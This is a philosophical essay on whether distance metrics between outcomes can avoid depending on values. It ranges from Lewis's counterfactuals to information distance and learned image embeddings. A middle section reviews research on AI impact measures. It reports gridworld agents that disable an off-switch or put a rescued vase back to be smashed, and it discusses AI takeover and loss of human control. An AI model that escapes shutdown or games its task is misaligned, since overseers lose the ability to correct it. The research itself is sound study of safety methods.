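Lewis needed similarity between whole worlds to explain statements about what would have happened. On his account, "If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war" is true if some world in which Nixon presses it and war follows is more similar to ours than any world in which he presses it and no war follows. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that this makes the statement false. If a fault in the wire stops the signal, the world goes on much as ours did, and so seems far more similar to ours than a world ruined by nuclear war.

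Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied by ranking the respects of similarity:

1. It matters most to avoid large, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws of nature.
2. Next, the worlds should match perfectly in as large a region of space and time as possible.
3. After that, it matters to avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Approximate similarity in particular facts matters little or not at all, however much people care about those facts.

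If the laws are deterministic, a world that matches ours perfectly until shortly before Nixon presses the button needs a small violation of those laws at that point to bring about his decision. War then follows without any further violation. Stopping the signal takes a second small violation, and the world still doesn't match ours perfectly afterwards, because Nixon remembers pressing the button and has left fingerprints on it. Erasing every such trace would take a large and varied violation. The world with the war is therefore closer to ours, and the statement is true.

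Lewis started from statements that people accept and worked back to a ranking of worlds that makes them true. As Bennett explains in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, Lewis never meant closeness to rest on an offhand impression of which world is more like ours. The ranking is only a default. If Caesar had been in command in Korea, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Lewis thinks either answer can be right, depending on whether the context holds fixed the weapons of the war or those that Caesar knew.

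In another of Lewis's examples, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still angry. If Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. The first conclusion keeps the past fixed, while the second keeps Jim's pride fixed. Lewis takes the first to be standard because people ordinarily assume that the past would have been the same even if the present were different.

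The purpose of Lewis's ranking is to work out what depends on what. Someone who wanted a nuclear war and someone who dreaded it would both need to know what the button does, and could use the same ranking. Neither would use it to judge how *bad* each world is. Suppose Nixon never presses the button, and we score two false forecasts by their closeness to the truth. In one, he presses it and war follows. In the other, he presses it, but the wire fails and there is no war. By Lewis's ranking the forecast of war is the better one, although almost everyone would think the other is much closer to the truth in the ways that matter.

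### Interests that are not values

Lewis's ranking shows that a metric can depend on an interest without depending on moral or personal values. One test for this is whether people with opposed values would choose the same metric for the same task. Two pilots who disagree about politics and religion would both compare luggage by weight when balancing an aircraft. A firefighter and an arsonist would both treat wind speed as very important when predicting how a fire will spread. Once the task is clear, facts about aircraft or fire determine how much each feature counts. A defender of scientific metrics can add that almost every agent needs to predict and control the world, whatever else it wants, so some metrics may suit nearly everyone.

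But a modeller who wants to bound lost value has a different task. The electrician and the patient's family need different metrics for that task, because the relevant similarity depends on what each of them values.

A modeller can still use a metric designed for prediction, but the bound will be informative only if the differences that matter for prediction are also the ones the agent cares about. The pilots' metric for luggage is neutral between religions and parties, but it puts any two 20-kilogram suitcases at distance zero, so it is no use for returning them to their owners.

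## Does any metric on outcomes favour no values?

Unlike the pilots' metric for luggage, a metric that could serve every agent would have to favour no feature at all. Mathematicians and computer scientists have defined several distances that seem to come close. (Bisimulation metrics are not among them, because they compare states by the rewards they bring and the states they lead to, and so take a reward as input.)

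### Equal distances

The discrete metric, which results from counting every possible property equally, puts any two different outcomes at distance 1. It is the most neutral metric in the sense that, up to scale, it is the only one unchanged by every relabelling of the outcomes. A relabelling $\sigma$ permutes the outcomes, and it leaves a metric unchanged if $d(\sigma(x),\sigma(y))=d(x,y)$ for all $x$ and $y$. If every relabelling leaves a metric unchanged, two outcomes that differ in life and death must be as far apart as two that differ in light and dark, because some relabelling maps the first pair to the second.

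Relabelling the outcomes never changes the discrete metric, since different outcomes always get different labels. To show that this is true only of its multiples, suppose relabelling never changes $d$, and take any two pairs of different outcomes, $x,y$ and $u,v$. First swap $x$ with $u$. This may move $y$ too, but not to $u$, because $x$ is there now. Then swap wherever $y$ is with $v$, which leaves $u$ alone. Together, the swaps take $x$ to $u$ and $y$ to $v$, so $d(x,y)=d(u,v)$. All distances between different outcomes are therefore equal.

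In the ward example, the truth is "alive, lamp on". Forecast A gives the patient a 50% chance of death, and forecast B is wrong only about the lamp. The discrete metric puts A at distance 0.5 from the truth and B at distance 1. Like the pixel distance, it ranks A closer, which is the wrong order for anyone who cares about the patient.

The discrete metric gives much more reasonable bounds, though. Under it, any utility that runs from 0 to 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so both the patient's family and the electrician get bounds of 0.5 for A and 1 for B, compared with bounds as high as 90 and 50 under the metrics that didn't suit them. The bounds are never absurd because the discrete metric sets the same limit on how much any two outcomes can differ in utility. But this allows for an agent to whom the lamp matters as much as a life.

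Suppose the modeller leaves out the lamp, so that the only outcomes are "alive" and "dead". Forecast A is still at distance 0.5, but B is now exactly right, at distance 0. If the modeller leaves out the patient instead, A is at distance 0 and B at 1. Each of these shorter lists has its own discrete metric, and the proof applies equally to each. If the modeller instead adds every fold in the patient's blanket to the original outcomes, any realistic forecast will almost certainly get some fold wrong, so A and B are both at a distance of nearly 1.

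### What counts as one outcome

The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that nobody can list the outcomes without judging what it is rational to care about. His example is Maurice, who would choose Rome over mountaineering, staying at home over Rome, and mountaineering over staying at home. These preferences seem circular, which most theories of rational choice forbid. Maurice replies that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if the alternative was Rome. On his view, staying at home is a different outcome in each case, so his preferences are not circular.

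But anyone could excuse any circular preferences in this way, and then the rule against them would forbid nothing. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence then depends on whether avoiding cowardice is a good enough reason for a preference, which is a question about values.

A modeller who follows Broome and wants to serve all agents keeps the lamp on the list, because the electrician can rationally care about it, and probably removes the folds in the blanket. The discrete metric then treats all reasonable concerns alike, but only after someone has decided which concerns are reasonable.

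The discrete metric gives a useful ranking of forecasts only if the modeller merges some outcomes, and merging two outcomes means treating the difference between them as worthless. The modeller could avoid deciding which outcomes to merge by counting every physical difference, but I don't think this helps, because all realistic forecasts of a whole world would then be about equally wrong.

### The shortest program

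A second candidate measures how hard it is for a computer to turn one description into another. Let $K(y\mid x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string $y$ when given the string $x$. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, define the distance between two strings as

$$E(x,y)=\max\{K(y\mid x),\,K(x\mid y)\}.$$

They prove that a single program of about this length can do both conversions. A photograph and its negative, for example, differ in every pixel but are close by this measure, because a very short program can invert a picture.

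The distance is neutral in the sense that it takes account of every kind of similarity a computer could detect. To state this exactly, call a distance $D$ *admissible* if it meets three conditions:

- It is a metric on strings.
- A computer can approximate it from above, with estimates that fall towards the true value.
- For every $x$, the sum of $2^{-D(x,y)}$ over all other strings $y$ is at most 1. This implies that at most $2^r$ other strings lie within distance $r$ of $x$.

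Bennett and colleagues prove that for every admissible $D$ there is a constant $c$ such that $E(x,y)\le D(x,y)+c$ for all $x$ and $y$. So if two strings are close under any admissible $D$, they are also close under $E$. (For $E$ to be an exact metric, one must add a fixed constant to the distance between different strings.) Li, Chen and colleagues show in *The Similarity Metric* that the result does not need the triangle inequality.

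This kind of neutrality is incompatible with the previous kind. The third condition excludes the discrete metric, because under that metric infinitely many strings are at distance 1 from any given string. Bennett and colleagues say they want to exclude it.

Information distance also answers Miller's puzzle about the weather. If a short program can translate between two vocabularies, switching between them changes the distance between two records by at most slightly more than the translator's length. For years of weather data, "hot, rainy, windy" and "hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan" therefore give nearly the same distances. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, a paper on the psychology of similarity, says that minimal distances like this one make "the least commitment" to any specific similarity metric.

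But the theorem guarantees only that information distance never misses a similarity. The distance can easily be small between outcomes that differ in an important way. Suppose a record of the ward is a million bits long, and one bit is 1 if the patient is alive. A program that flips that bit needs to specify only which bit to flip. Li and colleagues give a simple code for such changes, which takes about 79 bits here. If the patient's bit always comes first, the program is just "flip the first bit", and its length doesn't depend on the record's length. Flipping the lamp's bit takes a program of about the same length.

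But random noise takes a long program to describe. There are about $2^{11{,}400}$ ways to choose a thousand bits out of a million, so for almost all of them the shortest program that flips exactly those bits is more than 11,000 bits long. A forecast that gets a thousand specks of camera noise wrong is therefore over a hundred times further from the truth than one that gets the patient's survival wrong. The patient utility has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1/79, so the bound for the noisy forecast is well over 100. That bound is useless to the family, because the forecast is right about everything they care about.

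The constant $c$ is another weakness. According to *Normalized Information Distance* (2008), switching from one universal programming language to another changes every distance by at most $c$. This hardly matters for genomes with millions of letters, but the distances between the ward's four outcomes are all small, and $c$ may be larger than any of them. Without contradicting the theorem, a programmer could design a language with a one-symbol command that switches the lamp and no short way to change "alive" to "dead" or the reverse.

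Li and colleagues also had to adapt the distance to its purpose. *E. coli* and *H. influenzae* are closely related bacteria, but the first has about 4.8 million base pairs and the second about 1.9 million. Under $E$, *H. influenzae* is closer to an unrelated bacterium of its own size than to *E. coli*. They therefore divided the distance by the information content of the more complex string.

No program can compute $K$ exactly, so Li and colleagues estimated it by compressing files with standard software. Without any information about biology or linguistics, their method produced plausible family trees for 20 mammals and for 52 languages, the latter from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This is good evidence that compression can detect common descent. But they divided by complexity because they wanted to measure relatedness. Someone who wanted to know how much DNA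 a laboratory would have to synthesise might prefer the undivided distance.

### Penalties for changing the world

The most determined search for a value-neutral distance comes from research on AI safety. Someone who asks a powerful AI to cure a patient's cancer doesn't want it to kill the patient, or to take over the hospital, but can't list everything it should leave alone. Researchers therefore looked for an *impact measure*, a general measure of how far an AI has moved the world from where it would otherwise have been. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) give the AI the utility

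$$U=u-\mu R,$$

where $u$ rewards the task, $R$ measures impact, and $\mu$ sets how much impact counts.

Any action eventually changes the position of almost every particle, but Armstrong and Levinstein say they want to prevent only *important* impact. It matters little if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been, but a great deal if the AI eliminates all humans.

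Armstrong and Levinstein first propose describing the world by billions of varied variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all these variables count as the same. $R$ is then the largest change that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. Like the discrete metric, this approach has no degrees of distance between worlds, so it depends on which worlds the modeller counts as the same. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that with enough variables, even a very clever AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them, so they are not looking for a perfect list. This hope is reasonable for takeovers, but the approach offers less protection against a harm that affects only a few people.

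Another proposal uses a large set of utilities and penalises the AI if turning it on changes the expected value of any of them. This penalty resembles the distance that a set of utilities induces. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest including roughly everything that humans may care about, plus other utilities as a precaution, so the choice of utilities explicitly depends on human values.

They also consider comparing the general shapes of two probability distributions over worlds, using features such as their means and variances. They note that these features depend on "the underlying metric on the set of worlds", and hope that many natural metrics would give similar answers. But in the ward example, the pixel and bedside distances rank the two forecasts in opposite orders, so that hope holds there only if one of the distances is excluded as unnatural.

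### What an agent can still reach

Reachability seems more promising, because it depends on how the world works rather than on how anyone describes its features. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) start with $R(s;z)$, which measures how easily an agent in state $s$ can get to state $z$. If the fastest route takes $N$ steps for certain, $R(s;z)=\gamma^N$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 1, it is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. The *relative reachability* distance of a state $s$ from a baseline state $b$ is the average loss of reachability over all $n$ states:

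$$d(s;b)=\frac1n\sum_z\max\bigl(R(b;z)-R(s;z),\,0\bigr).$$

This is a directed distance, since it counts options that the agent loses but not those it gains.

The formula works well in the ward example. Let $\gamma$ be 1, and suppose the lamp has a working switch but nobody can revive the dead. While the patient is alive, all four states are reachable. After the patient dies, only two are, so death is at distance 2/4, or 0.5. Switching off the lamp is at distance 0, because anyone can switch it on again. Forecast A is therefore at an average distance of 0.25 from the truth, and B is at 0. This ranks B above A, as the family would, although the formula has no term for the value of life.

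However, the formula gives this answer because death is irreversible, not because it is bad. If the bulb burns out and there are no spares, the formula also gives 0.5, because the two states with the lamp on become unreachable. It gives 0 for a day of agony that has no lasting effects, because every state is as reachable afterwards as before.

The answer also depends on how finely the model describes each feature. Suppose the lamp has 99 levels of brightness as well as "burnt out", so there are 200 states. Death makes half of them unreachable and still counts as 0.5, but a burnt-out bulb now makes 198 of them unreachable and counts as 0.99. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest giving the states weights, which a system could learn from human feedback.

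They tested relative reachability in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner would trap it, while pushing it to the right would leave it movable, but the agent could not restore the exact starting position after either move. A simpler measure, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline, gave both moves the maximum penalty, and the agent trapped the box. Relative reachability penalised trapping the box more, because doing so rules out more states, and the agent pushed the box to the right.

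The choice of baseline mattered as much as the distance. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry human. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with the relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt, because the human eating it would have removed options. They left it alone when the baseline was what would have happened if they had done nothing. But when the task was to rescue a vase from the belt, several versions with that baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, as it would have been without them. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment solved this problem.

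Krakovna and colleagues note that this baseline could fail too. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

None of these formulas refers to human preferences. But the researchers judged them by a performance score that represented the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. A designer who wanted the sushi to stay uneaten would have drawn the opposite conclusion about baselines.

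### Keeping many goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a set of auxiliary goals that the designer supplies. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most that the agent could expect to achieve on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

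$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

The agent's task reward then falls by a multiple of this penalty, which is usually first divided by the total the agent could achieve on all the goals by doing nothing.

Each term of the sum is a utility-induced distance, with attainable value in place of utility. One can still argue that the method is neutral, because the goals may be random and need not include what people want. Turner and colleagues reason that breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one.

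In the ward without spare bulbs, suppose one goal is for the patient to be alive and another is for the lamp to be on. The patient's death lowers the score on the first goal by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, while a burnt-out bulb does the reverse. With $p$ copies of the first goal and $q$ copies of the second, the penalty is $p$ for the death and $q$ for the bulb, so by choosing the goals the designer can make the ratio of the penalties any positive rational number.

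Choosing goals at random does not remove this freedom. Suppose each goal assigns every state an independent random value between 0 and 1, as in the gridworld experiments of Turner and colleagues. An agent pursuing the goal moves to the best state it can reach and stays there, so with $k$ reachable states the expected value is $k/(k+1)$. Death and a burnt-out bulb each reduce the number of reachable states from four to two, so each causes an expected loss of $4/5-2/3$, or about 0.13.

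With 99 levels of brightness, death reduces the number of reachable states from 200 to 100, an expected loss of 0.005. The burnt-out bulb reduces it from 200 to 2, a loss of 0.33, about 67 times as much. Random goals are neutral between the states on a list, so they have the same weakness as the discrete metric.

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, each with one thing the agent should avoid: trapping a crate, bumping into a human, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a human. With an accurate model of its world, the agent got the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability failed with the off-switch and the vase, though they expect it would also pass all five if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. They chose to penalise gains to keep the agent under human control. An agent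 that escapes shutdown can achieve more, so penalising gains discourages it from trying to escape.

Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. This seems right for the gridworlds, and in the ward calculation irreversible losses also reduce the attainable value of random goals on average. But the relative size of two losses depends on the list of states.

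The next test used SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for reducing side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave the agent a single auxiliary goal, to maximise a number that a neural network had learned to compute from the screen during random exploration. On four tasks, the agent's side effects were 28%, 75%, 63% and 39% of those of a standard agent with no penalty.

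They then replaced the learned number with a random combination of what was on the screen. This agent had as many side effects as the standard agent on the second task, but avoided 48% of them on the fourth. The penalty formula was the same, so the results depended on the goal. A cruder penalty on the number of changed cells, much like the pixel distance, often prevented more side effects than the learned goal. But on the fourth task, where new cells appeared at random, the agent with this cruder penalty usually earned no reward at all.

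To score side effects, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance between the final pattern of green cells and the pattern that would have developed without the agent. They counted only green cells, so the distance they used to test a supposedly neutral distance itself depended on a decision about what matters. A later paper, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), replaces the auxiliary goals with any scoring functions that overseers supply.

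### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, strongly suspects, but does not claim to prove, that no impact measure can be independent of human values and prevent every catastrophe while still letting the AI do the things people want from it.

Objectivity and safety are easy to combine. Suppose the AI can earn at most 1 for its task and receives a penalty of 2 for doing anything at all. This penalty is the discrete metric again, multiplied by 2, and it guarantees that the AI does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that their own measures could have the same effect, because people might notice and discuss anything an AI does, which might affect the whole future. They propose exempting certain effects from the penalty, such as the content of the AI's message. This makes the AI useful again, but someone has to specify which effects are welcome.

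Victoria Krakovna described one of Armstrong's examples in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety. A robot crossing a room might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care about the spill if the water is ordinary, but it matters if the water is special. A measure without information about human preferences gives both spills the same score unless they differ in some other way.

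If a robot knocks over a bucket containing a costly mixture that a factory needs, many goals become harder to achieve, and attainable utility preservation would penalise this. But Armstrong also imagines that the bucket holds water from the last bath that someone's beloved husband took before he died. Losing that water would make almost no randomly chosen goal harder to achieve. Yet a robot could hardly move if it had to avoid knocking over anything that might be precious to someone.

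Alexander Turner had two replies to objections of this kind. First, people are too quick to conclude that something can't be done because nobody yet sees how to do it. This is fair, since Shah hasn't proved that it's impossible. Second, the method is meant to stop the AI from taking away people's power to get what they want, so that they can still correct it after a mistake. It isn't meant to discover what they value about the water. This is a good reason to use the method, but it concedes that the measure has a purpose. A loss of control counts as a large change, while a private grief that leaves everyone's options intact counts as a small one.

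Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questions whether distance from inaction would detect the most likely disasters. In a passage that Turner quotes in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Christiano imagines people relying on AI to steer them through a world that changes faster and faster, until they no longer understand where it is going. He asks in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more "objective impact" than the intended ones. An AI that helps to negotiate a treaty and improve institutions would change the world enormously even if everything went well. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) still call a formal definition of low impact elusive.

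In the AXRP interview, Krakovna agreed with Shah that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of values, but did not think it needed to be both. Designers can include human preferences through the features that describe each state or through weights on the options to preserve. Krakovna was unsure whether this is easier than teaching an AI human values in full, but thought that a separate penalty for impact might at least make the AI's reward easier to understand.

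A more optimistic reply is that nearly everyone may share the required preferences. *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* gives the example of telling an AI not to smash vases needlessly but to ignore convection currents in the air. People of all political, moral and cultural persuasions could accept this advice, so a metric based on it would be neutral between them, though not between all conceivable agents. That may be enough for vases, but it does not settle how the robot should treat the bucket, which the widow would want it to avoid almost no matter what and a stranger would happily let it kick into the pool.

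## Do distances learned from data avoid the choice?

A modeller who doesn't trust any formula can have a computer learn the distance instead, so nobody has to set a weight for the lamp or the patient. A neural network turns each photograph into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the distance between two photographs is the distance between their lists.

People still make at least five decisions. They choose the training data and an objective, which is the score that training improves. They often choose transformations, such as cropping or recolouring, that should leave the embedding unchanged. They also choose a layer, because a network processes an image in layers that each produce their own list of numbers. Finally, they choose a formula for comparing two lists.

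Even the formula affects how errors trade off. Many engineers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and take one minus the cosine as the distance. Suppose one forecast's embedding is 60 degrees from the truth and another's is 120 degrees from it. Their cosine distances are 0.5 and 1.5, so the second error counts three times as much. It counts twice as much if we use the angle itself, and 1.7 times as much if we scale the embeddings to length 1 and measure the straight line between them. (Cosine distance also breaks the triangle inequality, because two steps of 60 degrees add up to 1 and the direct route of 120 degrees is 1.5.)

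### Training a network to overlook colour

*Self-supervised* training uses images without human labels. According to *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), it mostly works by making embeddings insensitive to chosen changes in the image. In the *contrastive* version, a program makes two altered copies, or views, of each photograph by cropping it, blurring it or shifting its colours at random. The network gives each view an embedding of length 1. Let $q$ be the embedding of one view, $k^+$ that of the other view of the same photograph, and $k^-$ those of views of other photographs. Training lowers the loss

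$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{q\cdot k^+/\tau}}{e^{q\cdot k^+/\tau}+\sum_{k^-}e^{q\cdot k^-/\tau}},$$

where $q\cdot k$ is the cosine similarity and the number $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to it.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and there is one other photograph, whose cosine similarity to $q$ is 0. The loss is 0.31 if the two views of the first photograph have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and 0.13 if they have the same embedding. Training therefore pulls the two views together. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* that, in the ideal case, all views of a photograph end up at the same point.

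Suppose the photograph is a close-up of healthy skin and the program shifts its colour from pink to yellow. Training pulls the embeddings of the two versions together. A photograph of a patient with jaundice may look just like the yellow version, and it then gets the same embedding, because the embedding depends only on the pixels. If training makes the embeddings of the pink and yellow versions identical, healthy skin and jaundice are at distance zero, so a utility that depends on the patient's liver has no finite Lipschitz constant. The engineer probably chose the colour shifts to help the network recognise everyday objects such as cats and chairs.

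The same problem would affect a robot rewarded for how closely its camera view matches a goal photograph. If the photograph is a close-up of a red capsule, the robot could earn full reward by fetching a yellow one.

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for DINO, a widely used image network. DINO is trained to minimise the cross-entropy between its outputs for two views of an image. For a given first output, the cross-entropy is lowest when the second output matches it, so at the optimum an image and its recoloured version produce the same output.

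Xiao and colleagues measured what a network loses in this way. They added random rotations to the transformations in MoCo, a standard contrastive method, then trained a simple classifier on the embeddings to tell which of four orientations a picture was in. Adding the rotations lowered the classifier's accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Their own method keeps a separate embedding for each transformation, so that each embedding stays sensitive to one kind of change. On photographs of 1,010 species, it identified the species correctly 46.1% of the time, compared with 36.2% for MoCo.

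Even with their method, the best transformations depended on the task. A version with rotation correctly recognised 34.2% of objects photographed from unusual viewpoints, compared with 29.2% for MoCo, but 42.7% of noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted images, compared with 48.2% for MoCo.

Engineers shift colours because two crops of the same photograph usually share their colours, so a network could match them without learning anything about shapes. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) describes how colour features then crowd out the features that identify objects. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) found that stronger colour shifts substantially improve networks trained with contrastive learning, but do not help networks trained on human labels.

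Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, point out that ignoring colour is useful for recognising cars but harmful for birds, flowers and vegetables. The researchers replace arbitrary colour shifts with those that realistic changes of lighting would cause, from warm light at 3,000 kelvin to bluish light at 15,000 kelvin. The network then learns to disregard the lighting and keep the colours of the objects. This is a sensible choice for a botanist, but an electrician who wants to know whether a bulb is warm or cool would lose the information they need.

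In practice, networks don't become completely insensitive to colour. *Feature Dropout* (2022) objects to the usual explanation of these transformations because engineers could get complete insensitivity by converting every image to greyscale, but they don't, since many tasks need colour. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) reconstructed images from successive layers of a contrastive network, and the colours faded with depth. An engineer who takes embeddings from an earlier layer therefore gets a distance that depends more on colour.

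Good performance on a task doesn't determine the distance either. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) added colour statistics to a network's embeddings but had the classifier ignore them. The predictions stayed exactly the same, but on one dataset a random colour shift moved an image 0.15 further than before.

### Agreement with human eyes

Researchers often test a learned distance by comparing it with people's judgments of which images look alike. (Collecting such judgments in order to learn what people value is a different project, which the next section covers.) Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 judgments, most of them from people who saw a small patch of an image and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. The researchers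 compared these choices with a distance computed from the layers of a network:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i}\bigl\|w_l\odot(y_{l,i}-y'_{l,i})\bigr\|^2.$$

Here $y_{l,i}$ is the list of features at position $i$ in layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $N_l$ is the number of positions in the layer. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each feature's difference by its own weight from the list $w_l$. Researchers can set all the weights to 1 or fit them to human judgments. The distance with fitted weights is called LPIPS.

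Pixel distance agreed with people 63.2% of the time, and the features of AlexNet, an image classifier, agreed 68.9% of the time without any fitting. Two people agreed with each other 73.9% of the time. A metric could exceed that by always giving the majority's answer. If four people in five prefer one version, that metric would agree with 80% of them, while two people chosen at random would agree 68% of the time.

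Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, did about as well as the classifiers. Networks with random weights did little better than the older measures. This is some of the best evidence that a sense of similarity can emerge without anyone specifying it. But Zhang and colleagues used patches of only 64 by 64 pixels, partly to keep people from comparing the images in different respects. They ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle, a question their patches mostly avoid.

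Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, used whole images. They generated 100,000 sets of three images and asked people, over ten rounds, which of two images in a set was closer to the third. They dropped a set as soon as anyone disagreed, which left 20,019. They then tuned a combination of three networks, including DINO, on most of these sets. DreamSim, the resulting measure, agreed with people on 96.2% of the sets held back for testing.

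That number is high partly because Fu and colleagues removed the four-fifths of cases in which people disagreed. They also left out prompts such as "man" and "baby" because the image generator drew people badly, so human faces appear in less than 0.5% of the data. Tuning improved agreement with people about distortions such as blur and noise, but reduced agreement about which kinds of objects are alike. Fu and colleagues suggest that people who judge quickly attend more to appearance than to category.

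Both distances agree with people much less often when people are asked to compare images in one particular aspect. For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million judgments of which of three images was the odd one out in a given aspect, such as colour, pose or background. The table shows how often each method agreed with people in the three studies. The pixel measure for the 2023 study is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which ranks images in the same order as pixel distance.

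| | Zhang and colleagues, small patches | Fu and colleagues, whole images | Wang and colleagues, stated aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Pixel distance | 63.2% | 57.1% | not given |
| Network not tuned on the judgments | 68.9% (AlexNet) | 90.1% (DINO) | 58.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| LPIPS | not given | 70.7% | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | not given | 96.2% | 50.5% |
| Another person | 73.9% | 100%, by selection | 67.5% |

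LPIPS and DreamSim assign two images the same distance whichever aspect is being compared, so when people's judgments differ by aspect, the metrics must be wrong about some aspects. Wang and colleagues tuned a model that takes the aspect as a written instruction, and it came within 2.8 percentage points of the agreement between people. In a video of a camera circling a teacup, the model's overall similarity between each frame and the first mostly follows the camera angle and the sunlight. The similarity hardly changes when the user asks about the number of cups, but it changes a great deal when the user asks about the position of the handle.

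The model does not separate aspects perfectly. When asked to compare only the number of objects, it still rates two ducks as closer to two other ducks than to two of something else. But its main advantage over DreamSim is that the user can specify what to compare, so the user still has to make the choice that learning was supposed to remove.

### Same predictions, different distances

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that training can leave cosine similarities completely undetermined. They study linear models of the kind that recommend films. Let $X$ be a table that records which users watched which films. The model approximates it by $XAB^\top$, where the rows of $XA$ are the users' embeddings and the rows of $B$ are the films'. To predict whether a user will like a film, it multiplies their embeddings number by number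 and adds up the results. One common way to train it is to minimise

$$\|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\|AB^\top\|^2,$$

where the second term discourages large values. Only the product $AB^\top$ appears in this objective. We can therefore multiply each column of $A$ by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of $B$ by the same number. In matrix form, with these numbers on the diagonal of $D$,

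$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top=ADD^{-1}B^\top=AB^\top.$$

All the predictions stay the same, but the angles between films change. Suppose two films have the embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so their cosine similarity is 0. A user with the embedding $(3,1)$ has predicted scores of 4 and 2 for them. If we double the first number for every film and halve it for every user, the films become $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ and the user becomes $(1.5,1)$. The scores are still 4 and 2, but the films' cosine similarity is now 0.6. If we do the same to the second number instead, the similarity is −0.6.

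When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are films, one choice of $D$ gives every pair of different films a cosine similarity of zero. Their cosine distances are then all 1, which is the discrete metric again. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups. With shorter embeddings, reasonable choices of $D$ still gave very different item similarities.

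The problem depends on the training objective. If the second term penalises the users' and films' embeddings separately, the cosine similarities are unique, though Steck and colleagues don't establish whether they are the best ones. Another remedy is to train on cosine similarity directly, as contrastive methods do, but engineers often take their embeddings from an earlier layer than the one used in the contrastive loss. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their proofs cover only linear models.

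Distances between words can also reflect how often people write them. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine similarity in the language model BERT understates how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgments, and traced this to the words' frequency in the training data.

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, prove a more encouraging result. A latent-variable model describes each data point by a few hidden numbers, which a function called the decoder turns back into data. Retraining the model from a different random start usually changes these numbers and the straight-line distances between them. A distance is *identified* if it is the same in all models that give the data the same probabilities.

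Syrota and colleagues identify a distance that follows the data. To find it, take a path between two points in the hidden space, decode every point along it, and measure the length of the decoded path. The distance is the length of the shortest such path. Their proof assumes that the decoders are smooth and makes four further assumptions:

- The hidden space is compact, which for ordinary lists of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its boundary.
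- No two hidden points decode to the same data.
- A small step in any hidden direction changes the decoded data at a nonzero rate.
- All the decoders produce the same surface of possible data points.

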